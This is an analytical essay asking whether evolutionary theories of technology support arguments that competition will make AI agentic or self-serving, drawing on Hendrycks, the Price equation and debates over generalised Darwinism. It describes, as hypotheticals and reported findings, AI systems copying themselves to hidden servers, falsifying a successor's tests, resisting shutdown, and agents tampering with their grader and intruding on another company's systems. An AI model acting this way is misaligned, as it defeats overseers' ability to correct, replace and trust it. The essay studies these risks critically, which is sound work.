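# Does the evolutionary theory of technology support selection arguments for agentic AI?

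## The argument that competition will produce agentic AI

Selection arguments predict that competition between companies, and between armed forces, will spread some trait through artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether or not anyone wants the trait for its own sake. The trait is usually agency. Agentic AI acts and pursues goals, whereas tool AI answers or advises and leaves the action to a person.

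If such an argument is sound, a company that sells only tools because it thinks agents are dangerous will lose its customers to one that sells agents, so one developer's caution will not keep agents from prevailing. If competition is weaker than that, or rewards something else, the choices of a few leading developers and their regulators could matter a great deal. Proponents apply reasoning from evolutionary biology to a technology, so whether the argument holds depends heavily on how technologies change, a subject with its own theory and a long record of cases.

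### Three meanings of "agentic"

"Agentic" covers at least three properties, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them. Delegated autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Goal-directedness is the tendency to pursue an outcome by changing methods as circumstances change. Self-serving drives are dispositions to preserve, spread or empower oneself against the wishes of designers and users.

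A route planner on a phone has almost no delegated autonomy, because it only proposes a way to the airport and the driver does the driving. It has a little goal-directedness, since a driver who misses a turn gets a new route to the same place. A self-driving taxi has plenty of both. It steers and brakes without anyone confirming, and it finds a way around a street blocked by roadworks. But it shows no self-serving drive, because the old software does nothing to stop the operator from installing newer software across the fleet. A dispatch program would have such a drive if, as engineers prepared to replace it, it copied itself to a server they didn't know about or falsified its successor's test results. That would be true even if a person had to approve every taxi it sent out.

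Autonomy can also occur with hardly any goal-directedness. A script that deletes old files every night runs without anyone's approval, but it fails if someone renames the folder. Evidence that firms are handing more work to AI is therefore evidence of delegated autonomy, and it would take further evidence to show that the AI has goals, let alone drives.

### Natural selection without biology

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations are correlated. The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

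The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the third condition is slightly too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's number of offspring from then on. This requires height to be heritable, but not fitness. The usual modern version of Lewontin's conditions is therefore variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction linked to the varying traits.

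None of this requires genes. Lewontin noted that the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well come from culture. He also denied that selection needs competition for scarce resources, and gave the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain doubles every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, an even mixture will be 80% fast strain after two hours, though neither has taken anything from the other. Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation need not be random. Selection can work on variation that is already biased toward useful traits, though it then explains less of the outcome. His account also doesn't separate natural selection from artificial selection, so a breeder's choices count too.

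These conditions are so easy to meet that even cake recipes meet them, since recipes vary, cooks copy them with changes, and some spread further than others. The conditions don't determine how fast a population will change or in what direction. Predicting that requires knowing which traits correlate with reproduction and how strongly.

An evolutionary theory of technology applies the scheme to designs, treating them as a population with lines of descent. It explains today's designs by where new variants came from, what later designs inherited from earlier ones, and which variants people kept copying, using or building upon. A design's fitness is the rate at which people copy, use or build upon it, compared with its rivals. The idea goes back to Darwin, who saw that selection could apply to languages and artefacts, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) note in *The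 Selfish Machine?*.

The English novelist Samuel Butler was the first to conclude that machines would evolve to surpass people. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, he obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it he traced all machinery back to the lever, and the pocket watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He wrote that people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" and would end as the inferior race. He thought machines were selected for usefulness, with "subservience to the use of man" playing the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would still need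 people to build and repair them, but he proposed destroying every machine at once. His argument therefore included a reason to expect machines to suit people rather well, at least while people were choosing them.

### Hendrycks's argument

The fullest modern version of this argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions that sometimes favour altruism in nature will not hold between AI and people. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken the safety measures that people might otherwise use to decide which systems survive. He infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

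Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, to describe behaviour that helps an organism or its kin to propagate, often at others' expense. The word implies no intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an infected ant up a blade of grass for a grazing animal to swallow, but it does not intend to harm the ant. By the same usage, Hendrycks says, an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. This definition is broad enough to include the power loom, so part of what he predicts is just successful automation. The rest, deception and resistance to shutdown, is self-serving in the narrower sense.

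Hendrycks tells a story, which he calls speculative, to show how people could lose control of AI without ever deciding to give it up. AI agents get cheaper and better, and companies give them tasks with limits attached. At first staff check the output carefully. After months or years in which nobody has to correct anything, the company drops the checks to save money. An agent that has written advertisements for a year from detailed instructions is now told only to produce a new campaign based on past successes. Vague tasks require wider powers, so the company gives its agents bank accounts, control over other AIs, and authority to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do the same fall behind their competitors. Meanwhile some less responsible firms have replaced the limit "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their agents do better because they have more options.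 Eventually AIs run the development of new AIs, and human intentions have little influence.

Hendrycks contrasts this with a happier scenario, in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, prices it reasonably and dominates the market. He thinks this highly improbable, but the contrast is still helpful, because with one supplier and one design, competition would have little to select among.

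Armed forces face a starker version of the same incentive. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons if they deploy them, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Such leaders may well accept the 10% risk. In the accompanying story, commanders have always insisted on keeping a human in the loop, but they gradually drop this requirement because an adversary's attack might leave no time for human involvement.

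Hendrycks then argues that AI meets each of Lewontin's conditions. For variation, he expects many AI agents rather than one, because users want different things and because a varied group of systems tends to make better decisions than any single member. An individual adapts an assistant to personal needs, for example, while an army has different needs. For heredity, which he calls retention, he says that developers can copy a system outright, modify the last version, or imitate a rival's. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He adds that copies need not be exact, because the Price equation, a general identity for how a population's average trait changes, requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next.

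For differences in fitness, he lists traits that could help an AI spread, such as being useful or merely appearing useful. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business relies on it, is more likely to stay on, and an AI that gains influence and resources can serve its owner better and so be adopted more widely. He also interprets the field's history as competition eroding safety. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which later learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger but far harder to understand. The example supports the claim that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it is less relevant to whether the resulting systems want anything.

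Hendrycks concedes that economic and international coordination on an unprecedented scale could remove the competition and stop the process. He also concedes that, because selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, the open question is how intense the pressure will be. If cake recipes meet those conditions, showing that AI meets them is the easy part, and the argument depends almost entirely on the intensity and direction of selection.

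### The premises

Other people argue for agency without Hendrycks's emphasis on selfishness; the essayist Gwern Branwen, for one, holds that AI which acts will outcompete AI which only advises. A general form of the argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems vary, and later systems take over traits from earlier ones.
2. Market and military competition strongly determines which systems spread.
3. Delegated autonomy and goal-directedness are what this competition rewards.
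4. Designers, buyers and governments will not offset the effect.

If all four premises are true, they support conclusion A, that the AI in use will become more autonomous and more goal-directed. A could also come true without them if buyers like agents and engineers build what buyers like. The selection argument adds the claim that this will happen even if most of the people involved would prefer otherwise.

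The four premises do not establish conclusion B, that AI systems will acquire self-serving drives. B needs a further premise, roughly that systems which preserve or spread themselves against people's wishes will become more numerous than systems which don't. The two conclusions are easy to confuse. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, for example, list what might determine which AIs propagate most, and they put the ability to act autonomously in the same sentence as the ability to reduce the chance of being deactivated. Customers may gladly pay for autonomy, but it is less obvious who would pay for a system that can make its own deactivation less likely.

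Boudry and Friederich object that people breed AI much as they breed domestic animals. They also distinguish the selection route to B from instrumental convergence, the view that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay running and gather resources. On that view, self-preservation could appear in a system with no history of selection. If that is right, A might lead to B through goal-directedness, but selection would not have produced the drives.

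*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the further premise. With reasoning similar to Butler's, it argues that organisms evolved a drive to grab resources because they had to compete for them, whereas people select AI for satisfying its users, which breeds submissiveness and flattery.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026) model Butler's hope mathematically and find that it holds only under some conditions. In the model, an "aligned" AI spends some of its resources on serving people, while a "self-directed" AI spends everything on its own replication. Serving people is a handicap in normal times. But AIs of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and people help to restore them afterwards. If people preferentially restore the lineages that served them well, serving people works like insurance,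 and selection can favour a good deal of alignment. The advantage disappears if people are poor at telling which systems served them, or if the AIs become able to restore themselves. This suggests one rather specific way A could feed into B. The autonomy that removes the advantage is the ability to recover and replicate without human help, which a self-driving taxi lacks.

### What would count as evidence

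Most people accept some version of the first premise, so the most useful evidence would be about which traits persist from one model to the next, and whether these include tendencies as general as goal-directedness or each new round of training sets such tendencies afresh.

The second premise concerns the strength of selection. The relevant evidence is how often better designs displace worse ones and how much of a product's success is due to its design. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, gives mixed evidence. Internet Explorer lost to better browsers, but Microsoft's monopoly had propped it up for years. It also matters where selection happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) names gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent is the training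 procedure that adjusts a model in small steps so that it scores better on an objective. Developers and users also discard agents that perform badly after release, which the paper lists among the pressures that could become more relevant in future. If most selection happens in training, markets act indirectly, by influencing what companies train for.

The best evidence for the third premise would be comparisons of more and less autonomous systems doing the same job, with the costs of mistakes and supervision included. An experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, shows why the details of the reward matter. They put twenty copies of one language model to work on arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their written instructions. New copies replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered versions of the most profitable survivors'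 instructions. In one market, a wrong answer brought a heavy fine, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but copies paid for every unit of text they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Both markets met Lewontin's conditions, but they drove the same population in opposite directions. The second market did not reward bad arithmetic, yet accuracy fell along with length because the copies that wrote less also reasoned less. In a control that removed copies at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was too uneven across the ten runs to be statistically significant, but it suggests that some of what looks like selection may come from the way new variants arise. The experiment used five-digit arithmetic, which is very different from commerce, and it did not test autonomy. It does show that a test of the third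 premise would need a known reward, a control without selection, and measurements of traits that the market does not reward.

On the fourth premise, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside think people have only "nominal influence" over which AIs succeed. They point to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. But Hendrycks also supplies evidence against this view. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years under a regulator that must approve each design before it flies, and he recommends similar rules for AI. Judging the premise requires knowing how often buyers, regulators and treaties have held back a technology that offered its users an advantage, and for how long.

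Conclusion B requires cases in which acting against its makers' wishes left an AI system with more copies or descendants than its better-behaved rivals. Examples of such behaviour already exist, but they are not enough on their own. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

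Such cases seem more likely in some settings than in others. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing damage that could be serious or irreversible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls on its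 replication.

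## What makes a process Darwinian, and to what degree

A population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which richer people have more children and wealth runs in families. The population therefore has variation, heredity and a link between the trait and reproduction, which together tend to raise wealth. But children also tend to end up a little poorer than their parents, and among Godfrey-Smith's twelve imaginary individuals the two effects cancel, so the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last.

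Another of his examples has three short individuals and three tall ones. On average, the tall ones have more offspring, and their offspring are taller. But one tall individual has seven of the twelve offspring, three of them short, while the other two tall individuals have only one each, both tall, so the next generation is again half short and half tall. The same could happen with software if the best-selling autonomous product drew the most scrutiny and its maker responded by making the next version more cautious.

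Whether a population will change depends on the sum of two effects, selection and any change in the trait from one version to the next.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and in computing at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory, found a general way to do that sum. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, it is:

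Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Applied to AI products and their successors, the symbols mean the following:

- z is a product's score for some trait, here its autonomy.
- z̄ is the average score across all products, weighted by use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
- w is a product's relative fitness: the share of all use that it or its successor has in the next round, divided by its share now. The average of w is always 1.
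- Δz is the successor's score minus its predecessor's.
- E is the average over the products in the first round, again weighted by use.
- Cov is covariance, E(wz) − E(w)E(z). It is positive if high-scoring products also tend to have high fitness.

Cov(w, z) is the selection term, the change that comes from some products gaining share while others lose it. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, which covers every change in the score between a product and its successor. The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it holds for any numbers.

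Suppose there are three equally common products with autonomy scores of 2, 5 and 8, and that their use multiplies by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5. The average multiplier is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are about 0.73, 0.91 and 1.36. If every successor keeps its predecessor's score, the new average is (0.8 × 2 + 1.0 × 5 + 1.5 × 8) ÷ 3.3, or about 5.64. Selection alone has lifted it by 0.64. What happens overall depends on the makers:

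| What makers do to each successor | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its predecessor's score | +0.64 | 0 | 5.64 |
| Raise the score by 1.5 | +0.64 | +1.50 | 7.14 |
| Cut the score by 1 after an accident | +0.64 | −1.00 | 4.64 |
| Start afresh at 5, whatever the predecessor scored | +0.64 | −0.64 | 5.00 |

If makers add 1.5 to each product's autonomy score, design supplies about 70% of the rise in the average. If an accident frightens them into cutting each score by 1, the average drops below where it began. Average autonomy can therefore fall even while customers move to the most autonomous product just as fast as before.

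The last row shows what heredity contributes. Strictly, the equation requires no similarity between one iteration and the next, although Hendrycks says it requires some. But without any similarity, the transmission term cancels the change due to selection, and each round starts from the same place.

How much of a change counts as selection can also depend on which version of the equation is used. Suppose only the maker of the most autonomous product changes its design, and the successor scores 11 instead of 8. The average score rises from 5 to 7. By the equation above, selection accounts for 0.64 of those two points and design for 1.36. Godfrey-Smith discusses another version, which doesn't weight the design changes by fitness, and by that version each accounts for exactly one point. The results differ by 0.36 because the redesigned product was also the fastest-growing one, and he argues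 that neither way of assigning this difference is better in principle. If companies work hardest on their best sellers, there will be some reason to doubt precise percentages for selection and design in AI.

A large transmission term also doesn't show that competition is weak. Makers may add 1.5 to every score because a rival's agents are selling well. Competition would then cause most of the rise, mainly by changing what people design and only in small part by sorting finished products. A selection argument could therefore be right about where AI is heading but wrong about the mechanism. The mechanism matters because designers also respond to laws, fears and fashions, which can push designs in the opposite direction.

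Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how hard it is to tell the two terms apart from the overall trend alone. He simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. Songs became simpler in all three of his scenarios, and the three graphs look almost identical, but the causes differed. In one, selection favoured simple songs because they attracted more learners. In another, learners chose teachers at random, so there was no selection, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, selection favoured elaborate songs because their prestige attracted more learners, but forgetting had a stronger effect.

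Biologists rarely have this problem, because DNA is copied in the same way whatever it does, and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. The transmission term is therefore usually close to zero, and a steady trend implies selection. But people who copy a song or a machine change it in consistent directions, because they have purposes and limited memories.

Laboratory experiments suggest that these changes can be large. In a transmission chain, one participant reproduces a story or an artificial language, the next reproduces that version, and so on. Every version has exactly one descendant, so selection is impossible. Yet Nettle reports that regular grammar and other features that look designed appear within a few generations. He would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection accounts for most of the design. By that standard, engineering is probably not Darwinian,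 since engineers change designs on purpose.

### Fisher's theorem

People who expect evolution to make things ever fitter are often relying, knowingly or not, on a result that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of it from the Price equation by using fitness itself as the trait. If offspring have exactly the fitness of their parents, the transmission term vanishes, and what remains is:

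change in average fitness = Var(f) ÷ average f

Here f is the multiplier before division by the average, such as 1.5, and Var(f) is its variance, a measure of how much it differs between members of the population. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. For the three AI products the variance is about 0.087, and dividing by 1.1 gives 0.079. The average multiplier therefore rises from 1.10 to about 1.18 in one round.

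Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee steady progress. Selection reduces the variation it depends on, and average fitness stops rising once only the fittest of the original types remain. Without redesign, selection among the three products above would raise average autonomy to about 7.9 after ten rounds but never above 8, so a designer would have to create anything more autonomous.

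When transmission changes fitness, the guarantee no longer holds. If each successor's multiplier were 0.1 lower than its predecessor's, perhaps because new versions had new faults, the average would fall from 1.10 to 1.08 despite selection. Something similar happens in organisms. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, and the population settles where selection and mutation balance. A population on a high but narrow fitness peak, where mutations reduce fitness sharply, can then lose to one on a lower, broader peak. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

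According to Harris, self-designing AI is very far from meeting the theorem's conditions, because one round of redesign can change nearly everything. The derivation also treats each type's multiplier as fixed, but a product that doubles its sales this year may lose half of them next year to a new rival.

### Darwinian space

In his later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith asks how closely a process resembles the clearest Darwinian cases, rather than whether it is Darwinian. He imagines a space whose axes are the properties that matter. "Paradigm" cases, which can produce new and complex adaptations, are in one region, and marginal cases are further out. The list of axes is open-ended and includes how much variation there is and how much one individual's reproduction reduces another's. Four other axes matter most for technology.

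Fidelity of copying is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them and adaptations are lost, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied in cells like those of plants and animals. But perfect copying would leave selection no new variation to act on, so they class most computer viruses, which spread without mutating, as marginal cases.

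A fitness landscape is smooth to the degree that small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness. A population can reach higher fitness by small steps on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one it gets stuck on a mediocre design because every small change to that design lowers its fitness.

Success also has to depend on individuals' intrinsic features. O'Connor (2012), reviewing Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, contrasts an animal's limb length, which is intrinsic, with being struck by lightning, which is not. If survival depends mostly on which animals are struck, the population drifts and no adaptation builds up.

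Reproductive specialisation applies to things made of smaller parts that can themselves reproduce. In an animal, egg and sperm cells give rise to the next generation, while liver and skin cells, however often they divide, leave no descendants after the animal dies. Godfrey-Smith calls these body cells "de-Darwinized". In the opening review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Daniel Dennett explains that a body cell's prospects differ from an egg cell's because of its location, not any quality of its own. Cancer is the exception, in which body cells compete again.

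Godfrey-Smith suggests scoring populations no more finely than high, intermediate and low. On that scale a rough placing might look like this:

| Population | Fidelity of copying | Smoothness | Success due to intrinsic features | Reproductive specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | High | High | High | Not applicable to single cells |
| Dogs of one breed | High | High | Intermediate | High |
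| Car models | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | High, in a sense |
| Firms | Low | Low | Intermediate | Low |
| AI models | High for copies, lower for successors | Uncertain | Intermediate | High while developers control copying |

Bacterial evolution is close to a paradigm case of a Darwinian process. Dog evolution is further from it because, although dogs inherit traits as faithfully as wolves do, whether a dog has puppies depends partly on whether its owner has had it neutered, regardless of its merits.

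Cars are odder, because they don't reproduce. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, point out that male and female bicycles kept together will rust without producing offspring, even if they are oiled and polished. The lineage runs through the people who know how to make and use the machines. In that sense a car has something like a germ line, since a dent in a door doesn't appear in next year's model. But engineers read repair records, so some of what happens to cars on the road affects later models.

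Firms are even less Darwinian, because they grow, merge and go bankrupt but seldom have anything that counts as offspring. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish "subset selection", in which an industry shakeout removes some firms and leaves the rest unchanged, from "successor selection", in which survivors produce new and slightly different entities. Long-run adaptation requires repeated rounds of successor selection.

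AI models are hard to rank as more or less Darwinian because they multiply in two ways. A developer can copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, almost without error, but the developer's next model may differ from the last in most respects. The smoothness of the fitness landscape is also uncertain. Training works because small changes to the weights usually make small differences to performance. Buyers may respond less gradually, ignoring years of modest gains in reliability and then adopting agents all at once when mistakes become rare enough.

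For now, the running copies of a model resemble body cells. Thousands may serve customers, but the next model comes from the developer's training run, so a copy that behaves selfishly gains no descendants by it unless the behaviour influences that training. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary commercial use already selects for self-serving drives. It depends on developers keeping control of copying, because a copy that could get itself run elsewhere could multiply like a cancer cell.

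O'Connor warns against taking such scores too seriously. A population whose landscape is moderately smooth everywhere could have the same average smoothness as one whose landscape is half flat and half jagged, though the two would evolve differently. More axes would capture the difference but spoil the simplicity that makes the scheme useful. The scheme works best as a guide to which comparisons with biology are safe. What biologists know about bacteria applies poorly to a population in which engineers redesign each generation, and Boudry and Friederich make this point against Hendrycks.

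### The dispute over generalised Darwinism

Some social scientists think the differences of degree don't matter much at the most general level. Generalised Darwinism is the view that variation, selection and inheritance explain change in societies and economies as well as in living things. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008) give its main defence in a paper titled *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism*. They deny that they are drawing an analogy, which would mean taking one domain as the standard and treating every difference from it as a defect. They aim to identify what very different things share, as the laws of motion do for planets and billiard balls. They apply the principles to any population of varied, perishable entities that face scarcity and can pass on solutions to their problems. These conditions are stricter than Lewontin's, which didn't include scarcity. *Why we need a generalized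 Darwinism*, an earlier paper by two of them (Hodgson and Knudsen 2006), argues that the principles still apply when people act intentionally.

The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes object that the diffusion of new ideas drives cultural change, with selection playing a lesser part. Aldrich and colleagues reply that this is only a claim about the relative size of the selection and transmission terms in the Price equation. Transmission may outweigh selection, they say, but that is an empirical question and doesn't test the principles. They add that without selection nothing would get rid of useless novelties.

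Specifying the unit of selection resolves part of this disagreement. When a firm learns a better routine, the event counts as a change in transmission if the units are firms, but as selection if the units are routines, because the routine has gained a copy. A chatbot company that adds an agent to its product because a rival has one can be classified either way. The choice of unit also affects what "fit" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, once people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it reduces the fitness of those who have it. By the same reasoning, a feature could spread from company to company while making each of them less profitable.

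Other critics doubt that the theory has enough content to deserve its name. *Can Darwinism Be "Generalized" and of What Use Would This Be?* (Levit, Hossfeld and Witt, 2010) argues that the theory's principles are not the ones that separated Darwinian from non-Darwinian biology. *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory* (Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues, 2014) calls the approach "both restrictive and empty". The paper considers it restrictive because it excludes other kinds of evolution, such as change by sudden leaps, without checking whether they suit economies better, and empty because it reduces Darwinism to an abstract formula.

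Dual-inheritance theory treats culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. In *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Houkes (2012) describes the philosopher Tim Lewens's modest interpretation of the theory, in which its proponents track how common different practices are in a population without claiming that the practices evolve by natural selection. Houkes agrees that some recent models fit this description but doubts how much they explain. He also thinks the theory's advocates have a more ambitious aim, to explain how culture accumulates improvements.

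Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that a cultural pattern can arise and persist because people keep transforming things in the same direction, even if nobody copies faithfully and no variant is selected over another. AI laboratories could all arrive at agents this way, simply because their engineers have the same training and they serve the same kinds of customer. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, offer something of a compromise. They treat models with faithful replication as a special case of models with selection, and models with selection as a special case of models that track the changing frequencies of cultural items.

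A common suspicion is that a theory broad enough to cover all this predicts only that "what spreads, spreads", and its defenders concede much of the point. Aldrich and colleagues call the Darwinian principles a framework that always needs further explanations. They say natural selection alone can't explain why some birds have dull feathers and others bright ones, because the answer may be predators in one case and mates in the other. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that a theory that covers more cases tells you less about each one.

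That is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it gives very little support to selection arguments about AI. A prediction that AI will be autonomous has to be based on facts about buyers, armies and engineers, and calling the process Darwinian doesn't make the prediction any sounder.

### Testing a claim about fitness

If a design's fitness is defined as the rate at which it spreads, then "the fittest designs spread" is true by definition and no observation could refute it. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have made a similar complaint about the Price equation, comparing it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child who doesn't know the game needs exactly this explanation. He is right that a definition of selection is useful, but it can't be used to predict which designs will spread.

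To predict which design will succeed, we need a measure of fitness that doesn't depend on which one does. For an AI product, this might be the full cost of each completed task, measured in trials before most customers have chosen. The claims would then be that products with a lower cost per task will gain users and that autonomy lowers this cost. Either claim could turn out false. Concluding that autonomy is fit because last year's best-selling product was autonomous doesn't test either of them.

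Even a strong correlation between autonomy and growth may not show selection for autonomy. Nettle equates selection with covariance between a trait and fitness. Godfrey-Smith also asks that differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction. Otherwise a trait can spread by luck, or by hitchhiking on another trait that increases reproduction. Suppose the product with a score of 8 grew by half because it came preinstalled on a popular phone. The selection term would still be 0.64, but there would have been no selection for autonomy, and the next preinstalled product might not be autonomous at all.

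Statistics alone won't settle this. The philosopher Samir Okasha has proposed splitting each individual's actual reproduction into the amount expected from its type and a remainder due to chance. Godfrey-Smith replies that an individual can hit its expected number by accident. For example, a product may sell exactly as forecast for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

A company could get better evidence from an experiment that gives randomly chosen customers versions of one model that cost the same and differ only in how often they stop to ask permission, then records which versions people keep using. It would also have to track customers' choices separately from redesign, by recording which products customers move to and how each new version differs from the one it replaces. Nettle cites a study of storytelling by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas that made this separation for disgusting content.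 It measured which stories people chose to read and, separately, how the stories changed when people retold them. Both processes favored disgusting content.

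## How new designs arise, by trial and by intention

Engineers who redesign a product usually know what they want from it, whereas mutations have no purpose. Many writers treat this as the main difference between technology and life. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, a review that applies ideas from biology to technology, describes genetic change as random and engineering as purposeful, with markets selecting among the designs afterwards.

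If that contrast is right, the selection argument's first premise still holds, because selection doesn't need random variation. But the more the makers' aims shape the variants, the less competition explains what AI becomes.

### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the growth of knowledge as "blind variation and selective retention". Blind trials, in his sense, can be systematic as well as random. A burglar who tries the keys on a stolen ring from left to right is following a system, but each attempt is blind because a key's place on the ring has nothing to do with whether it fits. If the burglar reads the maker's name on the lock and tries only that maker's keys, the attempts are partly directed. Variation is directed to the degree that new variants tend toward a goal because a designer or learner aims at it.

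Some theorists think that all direction comes from earlier blind trials. On this view, engineers guess well because they or their predecessors once guessed badly and remembered the results. Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) starts from Richard Dawkins's argument that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only known process that could, even in principle, produce the adapted complexity of living things, and extends it beyond biology. This view may be correct about the origin of knowledge, but it helps little with forecasting. Predicting next year's AI requires knowing what engineers will try with the knowledge they have now, however they got it.

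The historian George Basalla thought that artefacts descend from earlier artefacts much as species do, but that people create the variants by conscious choice. The anthropologist Robert Aunger stays closer to biology. He holds that new types of artefact begin as random mutations in form, and that even a designer's thinking is a competition among ideas that the designer doesn't control. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, suggests that the better explanation depends on the question. A pan has a curved handle because its designer wanted an easy grip, but technological change in general depends on many things that no designer controls. Brey adds that designers use a great deal of foresight when they create variants but have much less influence over which ones succeed.

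Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who wrote about the history of aircraft design, described how engineers can test variants long before those variants reach the market. When theory couldn't predict how well a propeller would work, researchers tested families of model propellers in a wind tunnel, systematically varying their dimensions. Each test was partly blind in Campbell's sense, since nobody knew the result in advance. But the tests were cheap, and later designers could use the results to rule out shapes that weren't worth building. AI developers do something similar with small training runs, so many of the variants they think of never reach customers.

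### Improvement without understanding

A designer can aim at a goal without having a correct theory of how to reach it. A series of experiments with a wheel was meant to measure how far people can get without such a theory.

Maxime Derex and colleagues published the first version, from Lille, in 2019. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by choosing where to put a weight on each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next. Average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, close to the maximum of 154. But scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster.

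Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) challenged this result in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They had noticed a flaw in the test, which asked which of two wheels was faster and offered a third answer, "no difference", that was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of how the reply came about, suggests that people who expected all three answers to be right equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time. The group built its own wheel in Lyon and wrote longer tests without that option, and this time understanding rose along with speed.

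Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. People's scores on the two-wheel test were unrelated to the speed of their own wheels, but the quality of their written theories was related to it. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment trains people to build wheels and then tests them on comparing wheels, which makes the flat scores in Lille weak evidence that nobody was learning.

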